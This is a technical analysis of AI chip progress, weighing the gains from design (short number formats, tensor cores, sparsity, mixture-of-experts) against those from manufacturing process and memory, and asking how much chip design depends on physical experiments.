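When half the inputs are zero, serving one user requires 50% of the weights, but serving eight users at once requires 99.6%. This kind of sparsity is therefore more useful on a phone or laptop than in a datacenter that serves many users together.

Accuracy also falls. When Qin forced the inputs of all linear layers of Llama 3.1 into the 2:4 pattern without retraining, perplexity rose from 7.23 to 14.14. Rounding those inputs and the weights to 8-bit integers raised it only to 7.34. Training a model with sparse activations from the start may work much better, but for existing models a shorter number format is again the better choice.

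### Mixture-of-experts models skip work without special hardware

The largest savings from skipped work come from the design of the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network, called a router, sends each token to a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, so it needs only about a tenth of the MACs. The chip multiplies ordinary dense matrices for the chosen experts and needs no index bits or special circuits. Any accelerator gets the same reduction, so it counts as progress in model design rather than a gain from the chip.

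Mixture-of-experts models do affect which chips work well, because the system has to store all the experts, usually on many chips, and send tokens to the chips that hold the right ones. Gupta and Mugazambi give this as a reason for changing the network of the TPU 8i. The 8t connects its chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so each line of chips forms a ring. With 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16, a message may have to cross half a ring in each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 links. The 8i's network needs at most seven, and Google says this cuts delays by up to half in communication-heavy tasks.

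Mixture-of-experts models also reduce the weight reuse that matrix units depend on. If each token uses a tenth of the weights and the router spreads tokens evenly, each weight serves a tenth of the users. The TPU 8i would then need about 2,900 simultaneous users to reach its peak, instead of 290.

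## Could the design gains have come without smaller transistors and faster memory?

Tensor cores and short number formats get more arithmetic out of each transistor, but the H100 also has far more transistors than the K20X. If the extra arithmetic units fit only because transistors shrank, Dally's factor of 2.5 for the manufacturing process is too low. NVIDIA's documents contain enough detail to check this.

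### Counting the transistors

According to NVIDIA, the K20X's chip has 7.1 billion transistors. The H100 has 80 billion on a die of 814 square millimetres (NVIDIA, 2022). The closest official figure for the K20X's die area is 551 square millimetres, which NVIDIA (2017) lists for the K40, a GPU with a slightly revised version of the same chip.

| | K20X (2012) | H100 (2022) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
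| Transistors (billions) | 7.1 | 80 | 11.3 |
| Die area (mm²) | 551 | 814 | 1.5 |
| Transistors per mm² (millions) | 12.9 | 98 | 7.6 |
| Plain FP32 cores in use | 2,688 | 16,896 | 6.3 |
| MACs per cycle, shortest format | 2,688 | 540,672 | 201 |
| Clock speed for that format (GHz) | 0.73 | 1.85 | 2.5 |

The last two rows follow from the published peak speeds and unit counts. The shortest number format is FP32 on the K20X and FP8 on the H100. Sparsity would double the H100's 201-fold lead.

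These figures explain the disputed gain in the ordinary circuits. Plain FP32 speed rose 17-fold because the H100 has 6.3 times as many cores and runs them at 2.7 times the clock speed (slightly faster than its tensor cores). Dally attributes only a factor of 2.5 to the manufacturing process. But NVIDIA fitted the extra cores onto a die 1.5 times as large, and better layout can't explain that, because the number of cores per transistor fell by 44%. Tensor cores and on-chip memory took up much of the new space.

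The tensor cores needed smaller transistors too. At the K20X's density, a die as large as the H100's would hold 10.5 billion transistors, or 13% of the H100's total. With the same layout, only about one in eight of the H100's arithmetic units would fit. The whole design would take about 6,200 square millimetres at 28 nm, more than seven times the largest die that lithography machines can print.

The thousandfold gain can therefore be split differently from Dally's account:

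$$1000 \approx \underbrace{7.6}_{\text{density}}\times\underbrace{1.5}_{\text{die area}}\times\underbrace{2.5}_{\text{clock speed}}\times\underbrace{36}_{\text{operations per transistor per cycle}}$$

On a logarithmic scale, transistor density accounted for 29% of the gain, die area for 6%, clock speed for 13% and operations per transistor per cycle for 52%. The 52% is the design gain from shorter number formats, tensor cores and sparsity. Faster transistors, better circuits and more power all raised the clock speed, so the process share is between 29% (density alone) and 42% (density plus the entire clock-speed gain), compared with 13% in Dally's account.

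Dally's 2.5 is still reasonable as a measure of energy. The H100 has 11 times as many transistors, running at 2.5 times the clock speed, but its power limit is only about three times as high. The new process alone didn't save enough energy to run all those transistors within that limit. Smaller transistors made room for the arithmetic units, and tensor cores and short formats cut the energy per operation enough to run them. Neither smaller transistors nor the design changes could have produced the thousandfold gain alone, so any percentage split between them is partly a convention.

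Some design gains require more transistors. In the generation before the K20X, NVIDIA ran the arithmetic circuits at twice the main clock speed. For the K20X's generation, it used more circuits at half that speed. Nyland and Jones (2012), in *Inside Kepler*, estimate that this took 1.8 times the logic area, cut the logic's power by 10% and halved the power of the clock circuits. Using more area to save power is much easier when a new node has just provided more transistors.

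Other gains needed almost no improvement in manufacturing. The P100 of 2016 and the V100 of 2017 were made on processes named 16 nm and 12 nm, but by NVIDIA's figures their densities are nearly the same, at 25 and 26 million transistors per square millimetre. Both have a power limit of 300 watts, and their clock speeds differ by 3%. The V100 has 1.4 times as many transistors because its die is a third larger, but its peak 16-bit speed is six times as high. Tensor cores therefore raised the speed per transistor by a factor of about 4.3 in one generation.

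The step from the A100 to the H100 was less clear-cut. NVIDIA attributes the speedup to 1.22 times as many processors, twice the speed per processor, another doubling from FP8 and a clock speed about 1.3 times as high. Multiplied together, these give a speedup of a little over 6 times. NVIDIA credits the new process with enabling the extra processors and the higher clock speed, which make up 25% of the gain. But each processor became twice as fast largely because it got twice as much matrix arithmetic, which also takes transistors. If that doubling in speed per processor also counts as a process gain, the share rises to 63%.

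### Chip specialization return

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, made this kind of calculation for whole families of chips. They call the part of a gain that better transistors can't explain the chip specialization return, or CSR. For two chips, A and B, they write

$$\frac{\text{Gain}_A}{\text{Gain}_B} = \frac{\text{CSR}_A}{\text{CSR}_B}\times\frac{\text{Physical}_A}{\text{Physical}_B}$$

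The gain is a measured result, such as video frames per second. The physical term is what the chip's node, die area, clock speed and power limit should make possible. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimated this term with a model fitted to the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. In this model, a chip of 800 square millimetres at 5 nm has about 1,000 times the potential throughput of a small 45 nm chip, but an 800-watt limit reduces that to about 300 times.

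CSR is whatever remains after dividing by the physical term, so it includes gains from better algorithms, software and circuits, as well as any error in the model.

Bitcoin mining, which calculates one fixed function over and over, is the simplest case. Mining chips improved 510-fold per unit of area in under four years. Better transistors explain a factor of 307, which leaves a CSR of 1.7.

| Application | Total gain in speed | Gain in CSR |
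|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining chips | 510x | 1.7x |
| Video decoding chips | up to 64x | none for the fastest chips |
| Computer games on GPUs | 13x to 16x | 1.0x to 1.6x |
| Image recognition on FPGAs | 9x and 24x | up to 6x |

FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The two figures in the last row are for the image-recognition networks VGG-16 and AlexNet. Running such networks on FPGAs was a young field when Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied it, with about four years of data. It was the only one of the four fields in which specialization was still bringing large gains. Even there, the fastest designs were faster because they used more of the chip, not because their CSR was higher.

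Moving to a new type of chip brought a large one-time gain. The best dedicated Bitcoin chips were about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as Fuchs and Wentzlaff's baseline CPU. Among the dedicated chips, the gain was about 600-fold, mostly from better transistors.

In an article for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff explain why the gains from specialization shrink. Engineers specialize chips for tasks that are stable, widely used and easy to divide into parallel parts. They soon find the best designs for a stable task, and each discovery helps only once. Parallel tasks keep getting faster as engineers add arithmetic units, but more units require more transistors.

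Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the resulting limit the accelerator wall. They assumed that transistors would stop improving at 5 nm and extrapolated from the best results so far to the largest chips possible at that node. They used a straight line for an optimistic forecast and a logarithmic curve for a pessimistic one. For games on GPUs, they projected a further speedup of 1.4 to 2.5 times. For neural networks on FPGAs, they projected gains of 2.1 to 3.4 times in speed and 2.7 to 3.5 times in energy efficiency.

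### What has happened since 2019

Transistors kept improving past 5 nm, and the FPGA data could not show how tensor cores and very short number formats would affect GPUs. Dividing peak speed by the number of transistors gives a rough version of CSR for NVIDIA's chips, though it doesn't correct for clock speed or power as CSR does. The figures are in trillions of operations per second per billion transistors, without sparsity.

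| GPU | 16-bit | Shortest format |
|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | – | 0.55 (32-bit) |
| P100 (2016) | 1.4 | 1.4 (16-bit) |
| V100 (2017) | 5.9 | 5.9 (16-bit) |
| H100 (2022) | 12.5 | 25 (8-bit) |
| Blackwell (2024) | 12.0 | 48 (4-bit) |
| Rubin (2026) | 11.9 | 104 (4-bit) |

At 16 bits, speed per transistor rose ninefold from the P100 to the H100 and then stopped rising. Since then, NVIDIA's 16-bit gains have come from adding transistors. This is close to the pattern Fuchs and Wentzlaff described, in which a new kind of circuit brings a large one-time gain and further gains depend on better chip manufacturing. In the shortest number format, however, speed per transistor has risen another fourfold since the H100. Their forecast was right about any one kind of improvement, but they made it too early to account for the gains from shorter formats.

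In a later paper, *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) modelled a set of applications over the eight nodes after 3 nm, assuming chips continue to rely on more transistors. Because transistors now shrink more slowly, matching past performance gains would take at least 78 times as much chip area by the last of those nodes, and manufacturing would cost at least 117 times as much. Yu and Wentzlaff recommend circuits that several tasks can share, which would make chips somewhat less specialized.

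### The case for old nodes

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues the opposite, that good design can replace several generations of manufacturing. The researchers chose 12 nm as their old node, partly because US export controls restrict China's access to 7 nm and newer technology. They estimate that a 3 nm transistor costs half as much as a 12 nm one but only 4% less than a 5 nm one.

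They first estimated how much a neural-network chip gains if its maker moves the same design from 12 nm to 3 nm. They divide the running time into the share that depends on arithmetic ($r_c$), the share that depends on memory bandwidth ($r_b$), and the share that depends on delays, such as waiting for a small operation to finish ($r_l$). Each share speeds up by its own factor $s$:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{r_c}{s_c}+\dfrac{r_b}{s_b}+\dfrac{r_l}{s_l}}$$

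For arithmetic, the researchers multiply a density gain of 6.7 by a clock-speed gain of 2.165, which gives 14.5. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because the memory is on separate chips and a 12 nm processor can use the same kind. For delays, they take the square root of 6.7, about 2.6, because extra circuits help less with work that has to happen in sequence. With the shares they use for language models, the result is

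$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{0.64}{14.5}+\dfrac{0.26}{1}+\dfrac{0.10}{2.6}} = \frac{1}{0.044+0.260+0.038} \approx 2.9$$

This compares with the eightfold gain that three generations of Moore's law would suggest. The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is only 1.45 times.

The result depends mostly on memory. The bandwidth term makes up three quarters of the sum, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the speedup only from 2.9 to about 3.35. The H100 has 3.3 times the V100's bandwidth, and with that increase the same formula gives a speedup of 6.2. The 2.9 is therefore an estimate of what better logic transistors achieve without better memory, though real chip generations usually get both.

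The result also depends on the workload shares. The researchers took the 64% from a hypothetical successor to the H100 running BERT, a language model from 2018. When they measured BERT on a real A100, arithmetic took 73% of the time, delays 9% and bandwidth 17%. With those shares, the formula gives 3.9, so 2.9 is not a firm upper limit. But the arithmetic factor of 14.5 is generous. In their own scaling table, a 3 nm circuit uses 43% as much power as a 12 nm circuit, so fitting 6.7 times as many circuits would take 2.9 times as much power, even before raising the clock speed.

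To test the formula, they predicted how much faster an A100 would be than a V100 and compared that with measurements.

| Task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ResNet50) | 2.0x | 1.7x |
| Object detection (SSD-ResNet34) | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| Language (BERT) | 2.3x | 2.1x |
| Recommendation (DLRM) | 1.8x | 1.2x |
| Speech recognition (RNN-T) | 2.4x | 2.2x |
| Medical images (UNET) | 2.1x | 2.1x |

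The predictions are close except for recommendation, and they are never too low. But this comparison tests only how the formula combines the three parts. The researchers entered the real chips' arithmetic speed and bandwidth, and the A100's bandwidth was about 1.7 times the V100's. The test therefore provides little evidence about the scaling factors or the assumption of constant bandwidth.

### Galileo, a simulated 12 nm chip

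The second half of *Defying Moore* describes Galileo, a chip design built as a grid of small processors. Each processor has a simple control core, a wide arithmetic unit and a circuit that rearranges matrices for that unit. Galileo leaves out the large register files and 64-bit hardware of a GPU. A small extra core in each processor sends data where it will be needed, so the receivers don't have to request it, and one transmission can serve many receivers.

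The researchers simulated two versions at 12 nm and compared them with NVIDIA's published or measured results on MLPerf, the set of standard tests.

| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillions) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Clock speed (GHz) | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Power (watts) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
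| Stacks of high-bandwidth memory | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Inference speed | 2.5x the A100 | | 1.4x the H100 | |
| Training speed | 2.2x the A100 | | 1.1x the H100 | |

The G7 is much smaller than the A100, at 498 square millimetres, but has about the same peak speed, so its lead comes from keeping its arithmetic units busier. The G5 fills the largest printable die, at 830 square millimetres, and still falls 22% short of the H100's peak. It also performs worse than the H100 at training BERT, because the H100 uses FP8 for that task. The researchers point out that Galileo could use FP8 as well.

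These results are simulated, and some of the assumptions look optimistic. The simulation runs Galileo at 2.4 GHz, while NVIDIA's own 12 nm chip, the V100, runs at 1.53 GHz. If Galileo ran at the V100's clock speed and slowed down in proportion, the G7 would still be about 1.5 times as fast as the A100, but the G5 would reach only 70% to 90% of the H100's speed. The G7 would also need 4.2 times the V100's 16-bit arithmetic speed per square millimetre.

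Another weakness of the comparison is that it's unclear which version of the H100 the researchers beat. *Defying Moore* lists the specifications of the slower plug-in card, but the researchers took the H100's speed from NVIDIA's published test results. NVIDIA's faster version reaches about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has faster memory.

The tests also cover only training on a single chip, with models far smaller than today's. The G5 has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100. The researchers consider software a serious obstacle for any new architecture.

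Even if the simulation is accurate, it compares an efficient design at an old node with a less efficient design at a new one. Galileo at 5 nm would be faster than Galileo at 12 nm. The result is evidence that GPU designs can be improved, and that a good design can make up for being roughly two nodes behind. It doesn't show that better design can keep substituting for new nodes, and the G5 had already run out of die area.

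### Memory falls behind

Both the 2.9x estimate and Galileo's lead depend heavily on memory, where designers control less of the progress. At the rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the best NVIDIA chips (about 30% a year for bandwidth and 69% for 16-bit speed), ten years of growth compound to a factor of 13 for bandwidth and 187 for arithmetic. Suppose a program starts out spending 90% of its time on arithmetic and 10% on loading data, one after the other. Ten years later it runs

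$$\frac{1}{\dfrac{0.9}{187}+\dfrac{0.1}{13.4}} \approx 81$$

times as fast, less than half the gain in peak speed, and it now spends 61% of its time loading data. A program that depends entirely on bandwidth gains only the factor of 13.

Newer chips therefore need more operations per byte loaded to reach their peak speed. At 16 bits, the figure was 29 for the P100, 139 for the V100 and about 330 for the H100. Tiling and data reuse, described earlier, can reach these ratios for large matrix products but not for a chatbot with a single user.

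The V100 raised training speed much less in practice than at peak. NVIDIA's slides in OLCF's *Volta Architecture* (2018) list 12 times the peak training speed of the P100 and 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. In NVIDIA's tests, large matrix products ran more than nine times as fast. But NVIDIA reports that training on a full system with eight V100s was at most three times as fast as on eight P100s. Memory, links between the chips and work outside the matrix units probably account for some of the shortfall.

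Better design did help the V100's memory. According to OLCF's slides, programs could use 95% of its peak bandwidth, up from 76% on the P100. Together with the higher peak, this raised delivered bandwidth about 1.5-fold. NVIDIA credits the gain to a new memory controller and a new generation of memory from Samsung. Raising utilization further can add little, because 95% is already close to the maximum.

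Further progress has to come from more data wires or faster ones, because bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the bits per second on each. The K20X's chip had 384 wires to its memory, while the P100 switched to high-bandwidth memory and had 4,096. The P100's bandwidth was 732 gigabytes per second, more than twice the 333 of the best datacenter GPU in NVIDIA's previous generation. The H100 has 5,120 wires. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* reports that each carries 4.8 billion bits per second, up from 2.43 billion on the A100. Multiplying 5,120 wires by 4.8 billion bits and dividing by eight to convert to bytes gives the H100's 3 terabytes per second. The A100 and H100 both use five memory stacks, so nearly all of the gain over the A100 came from a faster generation of memory.

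Thousands of wires are too many for an ordinary circuit board, so manufacturers place the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin base with very fine wiring. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*, the H100 uses TSMC's version, CoWoS. The chips in each memory stack also need vertical connections running through them.

Here, engineers again need manufacturing experiments. They can simulate electrical signals and heat flow, but they need physical samples to find out how many connections fail, whether the layers warp as they heat up, and how many finished packages work. A faster memory generation also needs new DRAM chips, which memory companies develop in their own factories. If automated researchers doubled the efficiency of the arithmetic units in a year, a memory-limited program would hardly run faster until those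 factories produced faster memory.

Faster memory has also been expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew by only 5.6% a year for the top chips. Shorter number formats and larger on-chip memories reduce the need for bandwidth, but larger memories require more transistors.

### What works at an old node

| Source of the gain | Does it work at an old node? |
|---|---|
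| Shorter number formats | Yes, multipliers shrink by the same factor at any node |
| Matrix instructions and units | Yes, as the V100 shows |
| Structured sparsity | Yes, where models tolerate it |
| Less data movement | Mostly, but on-chip memory takes up more of the die |
| More arithmetic units | Only with larger or additional dies |
| Higher clock speeds | Partly |
| Saving power with more, slower circuits | Only if there is area to spare |
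| High-bandwidth memory | Yes, but it needs new memory chips and packaging |

The transistor counts allow a rough estimate of how much the first three would have increased speed without a new process. Suppose NVIDIA had built a chip as large as the H100 at 28 nm in 2012, with the K20X's density and clock speed but as many 8-bit operations per transistor per cycle as the H100. It would have reached about 100 trillion operations per second without sparsity, which is 26 times the K20X's speed but a nineteenth of the H100's 2,000 trillion. The H100's higher density and clock speed together account for the remaining factor of 19.

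Google built something similar. Its first TPU was a 28 nm chip, which its engineers reported in 2017 peaked at 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Fuchs and Wentzlaff cite it as 80 times as energy-efficient as CPUs on neural networks. But it loaded its weights from ordinary DDR3 memory, and Google's engineers estimated that the faster graphics memory of the time would have tripled the speed it achieved in practice.

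## Does chip design need fewer physical experiments than process development?

Design improvements that work on an old node don't have to wait for new factory technology. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI could speed up its own development, ranks software improvements as the quickest to take effect, followed by chip designs that existing factories can make without a refit. But Forethought also expects chip research to be harder to automate than software research, partly because hardware experiments have to be done physically. How much these experiments slow chip design depends on which steps need a manufactured chip.

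### From workload to layout

*Defying Moore* reports that going from RTL to bring-up typically takes about 18 months. RTL (register-transfer level) is the code that specifies what a digital circuit does in each clock cycle, and bring-up is the first testing of finished chips. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, call chip design a multi-year process, but they also count planning before RTL and debugging and production after bring-up.

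Designers start by studying the programs that the chip will run, which they can do in hours by running existing models on existing chips. *Defying Moore* reports that when an image classifier was trained on an A100, half of the time went to batch normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers, and only 31% to the convolutions that do most of the multiplying. A designer who looked only at multiplication would have missed most of the training time. On the older V100, the shares were 40% and 41%.

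Next, architects simulate possible designs, varying the number of arithmetic units, the size of the memories and the connections between them. For Galileo, their simulated 12 nm chip, the same researchers varied the number of processors, the width of their arithmetic units and the clock speed. The designs differed by up to a factor of five in speed per unit of area and six in energy per operation. The best design depended on the application, and building them all to compare them would have been very expensive.

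Engineers then write the RTL. According to Wong and colleagues, only 20% to 30% of the code in most large chips is custom logic from the company's own designers, and the rest is ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers. Other software checks the code for common mistakes without running it.

Verification, or checking that the RTL does what it should, takes much longer. Engineers simulate the circuit in software, feed it millions of random but legal inputs, and compare the outputs with those of a reference model. A full round can involve tens of thousands of tests and thousands of core-hours, so a company with a thousand cores available gets the results in a few hours. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a property, such as a signal never staying on for more than three cycles, holds for every possible input. This works well for control circuits but becomes impractical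 for wide arithmetic units.

Wong and colleagues estimate that verification takes up to 70% of a project's effort. In Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 engineers, verification took about half of project time. The last tenth of the test cases can take weeks, because engineers have to work out which rare situations they haven't tried.

After that, software turns the RTL into logic gates, places them on the die and connects them with wires. At each major step, another program proves that the new version computes the same function as the old one. Like all the earlier checks, the final ones run on computers. They confirm that the layout follows thousands of the factory's geometric rules and that every signal arrives on time across a range of voltages and temperatures.

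### Emulation before the chip exists

Software simulation is too slow to run much of a real program, so companies load the design onto an emulator, a large array of FPGAs. Wong and colleagues report emulator speeds of about 50 MHz, a thousand times faster than software simulation. At these speeds, one second of operation at the H100's 1.85 GHz takes 37 seconds on the emulator and about ten hours in software. Programmers can boot an operating system on the emulator months before the first chips arrive.

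Large AI chips need even longer tests. Siemens (2026), which sells such equipment, says that simulation and emulation can run at most a few billion cycles in a practical amount of time. With a faster FPGA system, Siemens and NVIDIA ran tens of trillions of cycles of an NVIDIA design in a few days. A chip running at 1.85 GHz completes ten trillion cycles in an hour and a half, so these tests could easily miss a fault that occurs once a week on a real chip.

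### Tape-out, fabrication and bring-up

At tape-out, the company sends the finished layout to the factory, which makes masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. Wong and colleagues put the wait for the first chips at 8 to 12 weeks and normal fabrication at three to four months. Paying for priority saves several weeks. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (Van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for 2 nm. Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, promises 50 days, or 15 for urgent batches, but does not plan to start mass production until 2027.

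If fabrication takes two to four of the 18 months, the other 14 to 16 months, or 78% to 89% of the total, are mostly spent on computer work.

A set of masks for an advanced node costs tens of millions of dollars, while test wafers are much cheaper. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) reports a price of $30,000 per wafer, so a batch of 25 would cost $750,000. TrendForce also cites an estimate of $725 million for developing a 2 nm chip. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* traces that number to the consultancy IBS and says it assumes a company with no existing designs to reuse. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* adds that it probably covers a whole family of chips. Each tape-out is therefore a small part of the development budget, though still expensive to repeat. Delays can cost even more,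 with Wong and colleagues estimating that three months can cost billions of dollars.

During bring-up, engineers power on the chips and test them for faults. They can work around many of these in firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. They also run chips at high temperature, usually for 72 to 168 hours, to expose early failures. Some faults require a respin, a corrected version of the chip made with new masks. A small correction may change only the wiring, and engineers can test it on an existing chip by cutting and adding wires with an ion beam. A larger correction requires another round of verification and layout, and usually a complete new set of masks.

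Forethought expects it to take many months to produce enough new chips to matter for AI progress. This delay applies equally to gains from chip design and from manufacturing.

### Why process development needs more wafers

Process engineers also use simulators, which predict a transistor's shape and then its electrical behaviour from a manufacturing recipe. A manufacturer can even send its closest customers a first process design kit, a set of files describing the process for use in chip design software, before it has made any of the new transistors.

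But those early kits are very uncertain. According to Wong and colleagues, the next version draws on early test chips and short-loop wafers, which go through only part of the process. A nearly final kit needs measurements of real transistors under all the specified operating conditions, and manufacturers check its rules against millions of test structures.

Simulation works better for digital design than for process development because the designer has an exact description of the circuit. Software can prove that a set of gates matches the RTL, but no comparable description exists of what thousands of etching, deposition and heating steps will do to a wafer. Designers don't have to know, because the design kit specifies how fast each type of gate switches and how close together wires can be. Chip design needs few physical experiments partly because process engineers have already done them,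 and every design on the same node can reuse the results.

Design teams can test changes much faster than process engineers can. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* describes a gap between nodes of about two and a half to three years. At 120 days per pass, only seven to nine full passes could run one after another in that time. Process engineers run many variants side by side, and short-loop wafers come back sooner, but an experiment that depends on the result of the last full pass has to wait four months. A design team can change the RTL in the afternoon and have test results the next morning, and could repeat this more than 400 times before tape-out.

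Designers lose some of this advantage on the newest nodes because they start work with unfinished design kits. Wong and colleagues also report that Apple, NVIDIA and AMD work with TSMC on custom versions of the basic gates, which improve speed, power and area by up to 15%. These gains depend on the manufacturer's experiments. Design depends least on new wafer experiments when the node is mature.

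### The first version rarely goes into production

Computers cannot reveal every problem in a chip design before the first silicon is made. In the 2026 survey, only 5% of respondents who worked on chips other than FPGAs reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version was good enough for production. Siemens found 14.4% in 2024, and Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical level of about 30%.

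The long-term decline is less certain than it looks. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. The latest result comes from about 320 people, so 5% is about 16 people. Sampling error alone would be about two percentage points in either direction, which is too small to change the conclusion that first-silicon success is uncommon.

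Semiconductor Engineering quotes Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, which makes chip design software, as saying that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. They use the first version partly as a test device, so a respin doesn't necessarily mean that the first chip was useless or that the problem was a surprise.

SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists the five most common causes of respins in 2022, in order, as logic errors, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of chips that work). Logic errors are already present in the RTL, so a computer could in principle find them before the chip is made. They reach the factory because engineers ran out of time, misunderstood the specification or didn't think of the right test. Schirrmeister attributes 70% of respins to design errors that result from changes in the specification.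 Yield problems, by contrast, depend on what happens to real wafers.

Many respins therefore make up for incomplete verification. Better verification could avoid some of them, but probably not all. eeNews Europe's *Survey shows continued decline in first time right IC design* reports that the share of logic errors was stable or falling, while errors related to yield, reliability, safety and security were rising. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a product can fail even if each block is correct, the tests meet their coverage goals and the software starts up in emulation, because the hardware, firmware and power supply may interact in a way that nobody specified. Finding such faults requires running real software for a long time, and a finished chip runs it 37 times faster than a 50 MHz emulator.

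Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* found an especially pronounced decline in first-silicon success among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud providers. Experienced designers can also have trouble. Intel's Ice Lake server processor went through many new versions and went on sale 28 months after it first powered on in December 2018, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*.

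Each version of a chip spends two to four months in the factory, so a chip that needs three versions spends 6 to 12 months there, and faster computer work cannot shorten that time. This is still only a handful of physical trials per product, far fewer than a new process needs.

### How closely simulators predict real chips

Architects choose between designs long before tape-out, so they also need accurate predictions of speed. Outside researchers have compared several simulators with real NVIDIA GPUs. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) rebuilt the processor model in Accel-Sim, a widely used simulator, and tested the old and new versions on 143 benchmarks. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) improved Accel-Sim's memory model. *ACALSim* (2026) and *Sim-FA* (2026) describe newer simulators, though Sim-FA covers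 only a single attention program.

| Simulator | Compared with | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Accel-Sim | RTX A6000 | 32% | 543% |
| The same with a new processor model | RTX A6000 | 14% | 62% |
| Accel-Sim with Wang and colleagues' memory model | Four GPUs, including the H100 | 22% | – |
| *ACALSim*, matrix products | A100 | about 20% | 28% |
| *Sim-FA*, one attention program | H800 | 5.7% | 12.7% |

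Much of the error comes from not knowing how NVIDIA's chips work. Wang and colleagues had to time individual memory accesses to find out how the chips store and replace data, and what they learned cut the average error from 32% to 22%. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* reports that switching off one simulated unit, which fetches instructions in advance, raised the average error from 14% to 57%. NVIDIA's engineers have the full design of their own chips, so they can probably simulate them more accurately than outsiders can, at least once they have written the RTL.

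A simulator can also have a low average error when its model of the hardware is wrong. Giving the simulated registers a second read port and removing a small cache lowered the average error from 14.0% to 13.4%, but raised the error on a benchmark of raw arithmetic speed from 3% to 29%.

*ACALSim* notes that architects care more about relative than absolute speed. Its simulator predicted 4,451 cycles for a small matrix product and 7,770 for a larger one, while the A100 took 5,632 and 10,009. Both predictions are more than 20% too low, but the predicted ratio between them (1.75) is within 2% of the real one (1.78). For a medium-sized product, the predicted ratio to the small one was off by 8%. Errors cancel only if they are the same percentage in both cases, and a new design may rely more heavily on the part that the simulator gets wrong.

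A 20% simulator error is harmless when the expected gain is large. Architects could tell that tensor cores were worthwhile without an accurate simulator, because tensor cores raised speed per transistor about fourfold. When a refinement promises only 5%, the same error could hide a real gain or show a false one. Architects will therefore need better simulators, or more test chips, as the remaining gains get smaller.

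### Training runs replace wafers

Simulators can predict how fast a new number format will run, but not how well a model will learn with it. Researchers have to train models to find that out, as they did with the 4-bit formats. They can do this without a new chip, because an existing GPU can calculate in 16 bits and round each number to the nearest value the new format allows. This is slower but reproduces the rounding errors.

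The computation a trial needs is easy to estimate, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The table assumes that a Blackwell GPU delivers 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, or one petaflop. It leaves out the extra work of rounding and uses the same model sizes as the 4-bit experiments.

| Trial of a new format | GPU-hours | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens | 2,000 | 2 hours |
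| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 13,000 | 13 hours |
| 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 200,000 | 8 days |
| 55 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.8 million | 76 days |

The shortest trials are the least reliable. In the 4-bit experiments, weaker methods often did better in short runs, so a team that relied on two-hour trials could choose the wrong method.

Forethought estimates that training a new frontier model takes about three months, so a full-scale test of a number format can take as long as processing a wafer in the factory. More GPUs can shorten the test, but a wafer has to go through its steps in order. Researchers can also try dozens of formats at once if they have enough computing power. However, the same GPUs could be training or serving models, so format research competes with a company's main business for its scarcest resource.

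### Software and future models

When the first chips pass their tests, engineers still don't know how well the design will perform. Programmers can start writing software on emulators, and chipmakers send early boards to developers, but software tuning continues for years, as it did for the A100. A new architecture with immature software may look worse than an older chip even if its design is better.

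Designers also have to guess which models people will run once the chip is ready, as Google did for its newest TPUs. *Defying Moore* acknowledges that workloads could change substantially, which would affect its conclusions. In *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, an opinion article in Semiconductor Engineering, Brian Bailey complains that chipmakers take almost reckless risks to keep up with software.

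Designers can't use simulations or test wafers to find out what AI developers will want in three years. A faster design process would help, because designers wouldn't have to predict so far ahead. Matt Graham of Cadence, another maker of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers had already gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year. He said they are making more specialized chips, but nobody is hiring four times as many engineers.

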